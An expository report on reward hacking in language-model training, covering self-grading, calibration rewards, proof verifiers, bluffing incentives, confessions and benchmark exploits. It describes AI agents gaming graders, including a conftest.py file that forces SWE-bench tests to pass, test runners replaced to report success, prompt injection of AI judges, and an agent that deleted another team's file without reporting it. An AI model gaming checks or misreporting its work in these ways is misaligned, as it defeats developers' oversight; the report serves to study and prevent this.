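Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B using scores it gave its own answers. They began with 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five three times. The researchers trained the model to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest, then repeated the process with the new model.

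The model would have gained nothing by giving every answer a five, because the researchers discarded any pair with equal marks. Training rewarded answers like those the previous version had marked highly, not the marks themselves, so any bias in the marking could pass into the next version's writing.

| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length (first version = 1) |
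|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one round of self-grading | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model became better at both answering and grading, but its answers more than doubled in length. GPT-4 judged the wins in the table, and longer answers tend to get higher ratings. A blind comparison on 50 prompts also favoured the later versions, though the researchers were the judges. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were smaller, and the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 57.5 to 53.1. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their method.

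A model's marks can drift away from quality even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model mark a college application essay and suggest changes while another copy rewrote it, for five rounds. Three people then graded each draft using the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks rose and stayed high, but the human marks fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated marks, but they were closer to the human marks, which were rising by the end.

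The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the inflation. A GPT-3.5 judge that saw a single draft, without the earlier rounds, gave marks close to the human ones. The judge's marks also did not differ significantly from the human ones when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. In a related experiment with ten frontier models, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own, especially if they have just produced it. Grading in a fresh conversation may therefore help even when the same model writes and grades.

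### Putting a price on confidence

If an environment gives a model a fixed reward whenever it says its answer is right, the model scores highest by saying so every time, and the developer learns nothing from the claim. The claim becomes informative only if the environment penalizes the model when it turns out to be wrong.

One way is to ask for a confidence q between 0 and 1 and charge the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average charge is

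p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's report affects only the first term, which is zero only when q equals p, so the best report is the true chance. For an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.70 for reporting 100 percent, 0.30 for reporting 0 percent, and 0.21 for reporting 30 percent.

Squaring matters because, if the penalty were simply the distance between the report and the outcome, a model with a 30 percent chance of success would do best by rounding its confidence down to zero. Its average penalty would be 0.30 for reporting 0 percent, compared with 0.42 for reporting 30 percent.

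A charge for bad reports creates a new loophole if it is the only reward. A model can give an answer that it knows is wrong, report zero confidence and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by also rewarding correctness. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

c − (q − c)²

A model that accurately reports its probability p of being correct scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore always has a higher average score, and a deliberately wrong one scores 0.

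The same guarantee fails for another common penalty, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest attempt with a 30 percent chance of success would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 would earn 0. An honest attempt would score better only when its chance of success was above about 65 percent. Damani and colleagues show that their guarantee holds for suitable scoring rules whose penalties have an upper limit, which the logarithmic penalty lacks.

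They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They tested it by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different passages. Some questions lacked the passages needed to answer them. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on those datasets |
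|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's confidence reports much more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

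A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62 percent of the time would have no calibration error if it reported 62 percent confidence for every question. When one answer was right and another was wrong, the RLCR model's confidence ranked them correctly about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent, or chance, for the ordinarily trained model. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

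### Proofs with a self-assessment

RLCR needs a known correct answer for every training question, but a written proof has no short answer to check against. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and assess them itself. They had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and analysed it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker could easily find flaws.

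Their system has three parts. The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and marks it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians marked a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its marks came to theirs.

That reward also had a loophole, because the verifier could correctly give a bad proof a score of 0 but invent the error it cited as the reason. The team therefore added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's reports. They multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so inventing an error can reduce the reward to zero.

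The third part, the generator, writes a proof followed by an assessment in the same format as the verifier's. If the format is right, its reward is

0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

Here s is the verifier's mark for the proof, s′ is the mark the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the written assessment. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
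|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator earns 0.24 more for admitting that a proof has failed than for claiming that it succeeded, so it can no longer gain by praising everything it writes. Because the formula uses absolute error, not squared error, it rewards the generator for guessing the most likely mark rather than for stating its confidence. A generator that thinks a proof has a 60 percent chance of getting 1 and a 40 percent chance of getting 0 does best by claiming 1 rather than 0.6.

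The formula could also encourage the generator to give up on very hard problems. Suppose it cannot find the flaws in its serious attempts and always claims success. If a fraction p of those attempts deserve full marks and the rest get 0, its average reward is p. Writing an obviously broken proof and admitting it earns 0.24, so giving up gives a higher average reward whenever p is below 24 percent. This resembles the incentive that led Composer to postpone risky edits. The incentive to give up is weaker for a generator that can find its own mistakes, because it can also earn 0.24 by admitting that a serious attempt failed. This calculation doesn't establish that the generator gives up in practice, and Shao and colleagues describe one that keeps refining hard proofs.

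### Whether the loophole moved to the verifier

In this design, the generator's self-assessment earns reward only by agreeing with the verifier, so the reward is only as reliable as the verifier. If a generator learns to write false proofs that the verifier accepts, it can give itself the top score and collect the whole reward.

The best evidence that the generator did not learn to fool the verifier on a large scale comes from competition problems, because mathematicians graded those proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the highest human score was 90. If the generator had mainly learned to fool the verifier, human graders should have given low scores to the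 proofs that the verifier rated highest.

These results required a lot of computing. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. The results also cover only 24 problems. Because they come from the system as a whole, they don't show how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed.

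Other figures are weaker evidence because the system graded itself. After the meta-verifier was added to the verifier's training, the average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier assigned those scores. They would have risen just as much if the verifier had only learned to write reports that the meta-verifier scored highly. The verifier's grades remained as accurate as before on proofs that mathematicians had graded, which is more reassuring. The team also used its own final verifier to compare the model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems.

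The system also eventually supplied its own training labels. As the proofs became harder to check, Shao and colleagues had the verifier write several analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check any problems these reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, that mark became the label. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof got a 1. This process replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in quality checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

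Repeated analyses are good at catching flaws the verifier misses by chance. If each analysis independently has only a 5 percent chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 percent. But if the verifier cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw at all, every analysis misses it, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier is trained on that label. The generator may well fail to recognise the same kind of flaw, because each round of its training starts from the verifier's weights.

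Other model judges have failed in this way. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted wrong results. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on style. Tricks that work only some of the time appear to be less dangerous. Gupta and Joshi report that a model did not learn to exploit a phrase that fooled its verifier half the time, because doing so didn't earn enough extra reward.

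### When bluffing pays

Some verdicts are harder to check than their opposites. For example, if a model says that a program has a bug, it can give an input on which the program fails, and a computer can confirm the failure. If it says that the program is correct, passing tests doesn't prove it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what models learn when training rewards the harder-to-check verdict without checking it.

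In their coding task, the verdict "correct" always earned b, even when it was a bluff, meaning the program was buggy. The verdict "buggy" earned r if it came with an input that exposed the bug, and nothing otherwise. The researchers could have checked every program but chose not to, so that each buggy program would represent one whose bug the tests miss.

Suppose a model that tries to expose a bug succeeds with probability p. Its average reward for trying is pr, while a bluff always earns b. In a group of n answers to the same buggy program, of which k are bluffs, the average advantages under GRPO (without dividing by the standard deviation) are

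bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

Training therefore favours honest attempts when pr/b is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. One of the coding models succeeded in 73.5 percent of its attempts before training, so the reward for exposing a bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

The researchers tested this prediction on two coding models, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They count a run as collapsed if the model ends up giving the honest verdict on at most 20 percent of the test items that call for it. In seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

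Runs that started with a ratio slightly below 1 could also recover, because a real check rewards the model for improving. On the easier logic puzzles, with a starting ratio of 0.95, honest verdicts fell to between 6 and 48 percent in four runs, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. The model's success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which pushed the ratio above 1. In four control runs, the environment rewarded attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate. The average reward for an attempt was the same at first, but better attempts earned no more, and all four runs collapsed.

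Rewarding honesty very heavily caused a different error. When the ratio was 3, both coding models learned to find bugs but also began to report them in correct programs. After 100 training steps, they judged only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs to be correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. At a ratio of 2, the shares were 79 and 78 percent. Each model uses the same weights to judge buggy and correct programs, so pushing it strongly towards answering "buggy" on the first kind also makes that answer more likely on the second.

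Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for honest attempts and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way gave honest verdicts at least 67 percent of the time after the reduction. For models trained with the lower reward from the start, that rate fell to between 4 and 15 percent, then rose to between 20 and 47 percent by the end.

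The collapsed models could still recognise the truth. On the easier puzzles, the researchers fitted a probe to the model's internal activity before training and left it unchanged. Given one puzzle of each kind from a collapsed model, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and many settings had only one run.

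Admitting ignorance can become a bluff too. In the school mathematics task, a right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a penalty λ. Guessing beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p)λ > 0, or λ < p/(1 − p)

The model answered 70.1 percent of the training problems correctly, so the simple rule predicts that it will stop answering when the penalty exceeds about 2.3. At a penalty of about 9, it learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything, including problems that it could solve. At about 3, it kept answering, contrary to the rule.

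### Reports on finished work

An agent that has worked for hours usually ends with a summary, and a grader may rely on that summary instead of examining every file. If the test suite fails to start, an agent that writes "all tests pass" may score higher than one with identical code that reports the problem. Training favours the false report when the grader cannot tell that the tests never ran.

Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated doesn't solve this, and the AI Security Institute found such answers unreliable. Admitting a hack can also lower the agent's total reward, even when honesty earns a bonus. Suppose a hack earns 1 if nobody notices it and 0 if the agent admits it, and an honest report earns a bonus of 0.2. The agent then earns 1 by hiding the hack and only 0.2 by admitting it.

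OpenAI proposed separating the two rewards in December 2025. After its main answer, the model writes a second report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't change the reward for the main answer. In the example, the hack now earns 1 either way, so admitting it brings the total to 1.2. Confessions can reveal hacks but don't discourage them. If a developer used them to reduce the reward for the main answer, the incentive to hide the hack would return.

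The confession also needs a grader, which may be easier or harder to fool than the grader for the original task. Like a verdict of "correct" on a buggy program, a false "nothing to report" earns reward whenever the grader misses the problem. A true confession is easier to check because it identifies where the problem is. Suppose the grader finds 30 percent of hidden hacks, confirms 95 percent of those the model reports, and gives a reward of 1 for a report it judges honest and 0 otherwise. Hiding a hack then earns 0.70 on average, and confessing earns 0.95. Confessing can therefore earn more than hiding even when the grader misses most hidden hacks, as long as it reliably confirms the ones the model reports.

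## Testing the three-way division

A confession could fail as a self-evaluation loophole, because the model writes it, or as a proxy metric, because its grader can miss things. Many cases seem to fit two kinds like this, so the division is worth keeping only if it still points to the right fix for them.

### Tests that are incomplete and writable

SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software bugs, has both flaws. Its tests miss some wrong repairs, and an agent's repair can interfere with the tests because the evaluator runs them in the same container as the agent's code. The evaluator restores the test files on its list but leaves new files in place. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues show that adding a nine-line file called conftest.py is enough to pass almost every task. PyTest, which runs the tests, automatically loads any file with that name, and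 the code inside changes every result to a pass.

A wrong attempt at a SWE-bench task usually belongs to a single kind, although the benchmark as a whole doesn't. A developer can classify the attempt by repairing the benchmark's flaws one at a time and rescoring the same attempt after each repair.

| Wrong attempt | After isolating the tests | After adding the missing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a bug the tests miss | Still passes | Fails |
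| Program the tests would reject, plus conftest.py | Fails | Still passes |
| Program with a bug the tests miss, plus conftest.py | Still passes | Still passes |

The top row is a proxy-metric case and the middle row is a tool-use shortcut. The attempt in the bottom row is both, and neither repair works alone. A developer who tried only one would see no change in the reward and might wrongly conclude that the repair was unnecessary.

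### A judge copied from the policy

When one model writes answers and a copy of it judges them, it isn't obvious whether this counts as self-evaluation. Either way, the copy is a worse judge than its general accuracy would suggest, because it may share the misunderstanding that caused a mistake.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and an unrelated judge accepts every right answer and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Eight of the 68 accepted answers, or 12 percent, are wrong. If the judge is instead a copy of the model that also accepts every right answer, but accepts 70 percent of the wrong ones because it makes the same mistakes, 28 of the 88 accepted answers, or 32 percent, are wrong.

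However, a frozen copy is a fixed grader. The policy can learn to exploit its mistakes, but training doesn't change them, so the flaw behaves like a proxy metric. A developer can audit a sample of its verdicts once and rely on the resulting list of weaknesses, though the policy may later find others.

A judge that uses the policy's current weights creates a self-evaluation loophole, because every update can change the verdicts as well as the answers. The average reward may rise because the judge has become more lenient, and earlier audits may no longer apply. The slowly changing teacher used in the majority-vote experiments is an intermediate case, since its judgements follow the policy's after a delay. Whether training the policy also changes the grader matters more than whether the two share an origin.

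### A bonus for tool calls

The empty code blocks in *DeepEyesV2* are harder to classify. Under the broad definition they are a tool-use shortcut, because they earn reward without helping the task. But the model didn't read, change or avoid any part of the grading process. The grader counted code blocks accurately, and the count was a poor measure of useful tool use. By that reasoning, the empty blocks are a proxy-metric case.

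The proxy-metric label leads to the better repair. Removing the bonus, or giving it only when a call produced something useful, would have addressed the cause. Restricting the tool or isolating the grader would have left the bonus just as easy to collect. Composer's broken calls are different because they kept failed attempts out of the training data, so the repair was to stop the tool from affecting which attempts counted.

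Both cases involve tools, so sorting by subject would group them together, while sorting by what the reward depends on separates them. The drawback of the second method is that it moves the empty code blocks away from the other tool-use problems they resemble.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed a well-known alternative in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They sorted failures by why selecting strongly for a measure makes it diverge from the goal.

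In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise. The highest-scoring attempts are partly lucky, so they are worse than their scores suggest, although selecting them may still improve performance on the goal. In the extremal variant, the relationship between the measure and the goal holds over the usual range but breaks down at extreme values.

In the causal variant, the measure and the goal normally move together, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. A thermometer's reading follows the temperature of a room, but holding a match under the thermometer doesn't warm the room. In the adversarial variant, an agent with a different goal exploits the measure, knowing that someone else relies on it.

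| Example | Variant | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that return random wrong results | Regressional | Proxy metric |
| Summaries far from the reward model's training data | Extremal | Proxy metric |
| Empty code blocks that earn a bonus | Causal | Proxy metric |
| The answer 1 to every problem | Causal and extremal | Self-evaluation loophole |
| Agents attacking Hugging Face to fool a scorer | Adversarial | Tool-use shortcut |

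Answering 1 to every problem fits two variants. When a model's answers to a problem agree, it is usually because the model knows the solution, so agreement is correlated with accuracy. Training can produce agreement without that knowledge, which is a causal failure. The second variant applies because complete agreement on every problem is well outside the usual range.

The two classifications don't match because the variants depend partly on the model. Qwen probably first replaced its test function by chance. An agent that studied the grader and planned the same replacement would be an adversarial case, though the environment and the repair would be identical. The variants are more useful for predicting what happens after a developer closes a loophole. A model with a fixed habit may simply lose reward, while an agent that understands the grader may look for another loophole.

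### Eight flaws in agent benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues took a third approach, borrowed from computer security. They reviewed known incidents of reward hacking in benchmarks and grouped the causes into eight patterns. The last column of the table, added for this report, matches each pattern to the nearest of the three kinds.

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment | Tool-use shortcut |
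| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Tool-use shortcut |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs code supplied by the agent | Tool-use shortcut |
| Prompt injection | Text in an answer gives instructions to an AI judge | Proxy metric |
| Weak string matching | The scorer looks for keywords | Proxy metric |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | The scorer accepts something easier than the task | Proxy metric |
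| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator believes a signal the agent can influence | Tool-use shortcut or self-evaluation loophole |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need | Tool-use shortcut |

Trusting untrusted output is split between categories because the output can be a test log that the agent has altered or the agent's own statement that its work succeeded. Excessive permissions may do no harm on their own. For example, internet access gives an agent no answers unless somebody has put them online. Wang, Li and colleagues stress that several minor flaws can combine into one working exploit. Any system that gives each flaw a single label will tend to hide such combinations.

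They turned the eight patterns into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions and built an automated auditor called BenchJack. The auditor uses a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores, search for the patterns, and build an exploit that earns the highest possible score without solving the tasks. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

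BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks covering software, web browsing, desktop work and command-line tasks. It built a working exploit for each and reached near-perfect scores on nine. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, it used leaked reference answers.

The researchers then alternated between attacking and repairing four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of tasks that BenchJack could hack fell from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent, and it reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds. BenchJack's own attacks had stopped working on those two, but a different attacker might still find a way to hack them.

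These results show what a determined auditor can exploit, which may be much more than a model would discover in training. The eight patterns are still more practical than three broad kinds for a developer inspecting an environment, because each leads to a specific check. But the list has a large omission because benchmarks rarely let a model supply its own answer key. A developer using only these patterns would miss a policy trained on the majority vote of its own answers.

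### The case for a single kind

All of these classifications may be unnecessary. In every case so far, an attempt earned the reward (R = 1) but got the task wrong (C = 0). The training update uses only R, so it treats a missed bug, a deleted test and an undeserved top mark in the same way. Skalse and colleagues defined hackability without mentioning tools or self-judgement. A developer can also estimate the damage by auditing a random sample of rewarded attempts, whichever flaw let the wrong ones through.

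This argument is right about how training amplifies errors and how to measure them, but it is less helpful for choosing repairs. Imagine three environments that each reward 300 right answers and 50 wrong ones. One has weak tests, another lets the agent rewrite good tests, and the last uses the policy as its own judge. In all three, the audit would show that 14 percent of rewarded answers are wrong, but stronger tests would repair only the first.

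The environments also change differently during training. Let x be the task, y the model's output, s the files, logs and tests that the agent can alter, and θ the policy's current weights. The reward in each environment then has a different form:

- proxy metric: R = f(x, y)
- tool-use shortcut: R = f(x, y, s)
- self-evaluation loophole: R = f(x, y, θ)

With a proxy metric, the set of wrong answers that can pass is fixed, even if nobody knows all of them. If the agent can change s, any wrong answer may pass. If the reward depends on θ, that set can change with every update.

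Fetched answers don't fit this notation well, because the grader works properly and the answer is right, but the agent had access to something it shouldn't have. They don't fit the single-kind view well either, since R and C differ only if the designers count the method as part of correctness.

The three kinds therefore work better as checks to run on every environment than as categories for sorting environments. A developer can find out what the score leaves out, what the agent can alter or read, and whether the grader depends on the policy. An environment can fail more than one check.

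### Whether a shortcut stays where the model learned it

The three-way division matters less if models carry their shortcuts into other settings. A habit of skipping one set of tests does no harm once those tests are gone, but if a model has learned to look for whatever its grader rewards, fixing the original flaw may not be enough.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 for the broader tendency of reward-seeking, which it defines as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well when it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

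The researchers changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented articles and textbooks written as if some fact were true. One copy of the model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

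If the first copy used comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both authorities would show no gap, and one that sided with leadership would show a negative one. The conflict between the authorities matters because a model that believes only that the grader likes comprehensions might assume that users like them too.

The team measured the gap at several stages of a capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. Across three features of coding style, the gap tended to grow as training continued. Gaps between authorities other than the grader, such as users and leadership, stayed small and fairly flat. The model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just more willing to follow anyone's preferences.

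The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The early version behaved similarly whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on which of these it had learned.

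Højmark and colleagues checked the measurement on models whose training they knew more about. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward hack had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5. They also trained three models, one to please each of the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the gap favoured the intended authority for all three.

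The main result still comes from stages of a single run that lacked the safety training a released model would receive. No matching run used flawless graders, so the result doesn't show that flaws in the environments caused the change. Successful training with a perfect grader might also teach a model to care about grading.

More varied training could strengthen such a tendency, because with a fixed amount of computing it favours strategies that work across environments, and reward-seeking is one of these. Suppose a developer divides a million rollouts equally among ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 100,000 rollouts. With a thousand environments, that number falls to 1,000, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn reward in all million. Variety can therefore remove narrow shortcuts, as when mixing the tasks stopped the label from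 triggering web searches, but leave a broad one in place. Honest problem-solving also works across environments, so the outcome depends on how often each strategy earns reward.

Experiments with other models have found less spread than this might suggest. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of coding environments with loopholes. Nobody told the models about the loopholes, but both learned to exploit them. The researchers had designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them. GPT-OSS still found one that did: it replaced the program that ran the test commands with one that always reported success.

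Both models then hacked more often in environments they had never seen, including a chess test, but the effect was uneven. They often stopped after the first exploit they tried, even when a better one was easy to find. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of transferable tricks and had no strong drive to maximise reward.

Wider misbehaviour barely appeared. Scores were near zero on all but one of six tests of conduct such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, and Kimi sometimes failed that one both before and after training. In another experiment, the researchers strongly forbade reward hacking while continuing to reward it, expecting this might teach the model to disobey more generally, but it didn't. They warn that their training may have been too short or too narrow, since nearly all the tasks involved software. AISI got mixed results in similar experiments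 with GPT-OSS and Olmo-3 models. The models learned to hack consistently, but according to Yudelson and Ivanov, even the strongest cases of wider misbehaviour scored only about 4 to 12 percent and varied a lot between runs.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave the model hints about two hacks. Across five runs, the models that learned to hack also behaved worse in tests that included blackmail and framing a colleague, while models that never learned to hack did not. Telling the models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable prevented the worse behavior in these tests, although the models still hacked.

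One likely reason for the difference is that the incorrect tests left no honest way to earn reward. The hints may also have encouraged the model to see hacking as a distinct kind of behaviour. Neither explanation is certain, because the studies used different models, tasks and tests of misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model defended this view when questioned, but after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had never read the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Training on documents can evidently change what a model professes without changing what it learns later. This is some reason for caution about the o3 experiment, which used the same technique. But that experiment measured behaviour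 directly, and Jose and Stastny found that the documents did affect later behaviour when they introduced a new association rather than having to override an old one.

Models that learn to cheat where the harm is minor can also cheat more where it is serious, if the tasks are similar. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained to imitate hacks that caused only minor harm, their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it caused serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. The models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, and all the tasks had a similar structure, so the result is probably weak evidence of how far a shortcut would spread to unfamiliar work.

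### What cheating rates reveal

Released models now differ greatly in how often they cheat. On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates below for the GPT and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

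| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is an average over 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

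The intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, for example), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be chance. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so the developer's name is a poor guide to a particular model's rate.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. It also pays for the public tests itself, although Faisal notes that it sells private evaluations to AI developers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses planted hacks to measure cheating on command-line tasks, as Roth and colleagues did with text games.

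An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model has a cheating rate of 8 percent whether it cheats every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or cheats in 8 percent of runs in all 25. The first pattern suggests a few specific shortcuts, and the second suggests a more general tendency. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can check for these patterns.

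Even detailed cheating rates don't show which training flaw caused the cheating. A model may cheat because a grader rewarded a similar trick, because a habit spread from other tasks, or because its instructions were unclear. A low rate could likewise come from better graders, from training that penalised cheating, or from a model that recognises a test and infers that the grader wants honesty. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2, credits changes ranging from the data used in initial training to grading during reinforcement learning, but gives no separate figure for the graders.

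A developer can trace a rate to a flaw only by training the same model with and without that flaw, as Wong and colleagues did with the LeetCode loophole. Outside researchers cannot run this comparison on GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, because it requires the companies' training environments.
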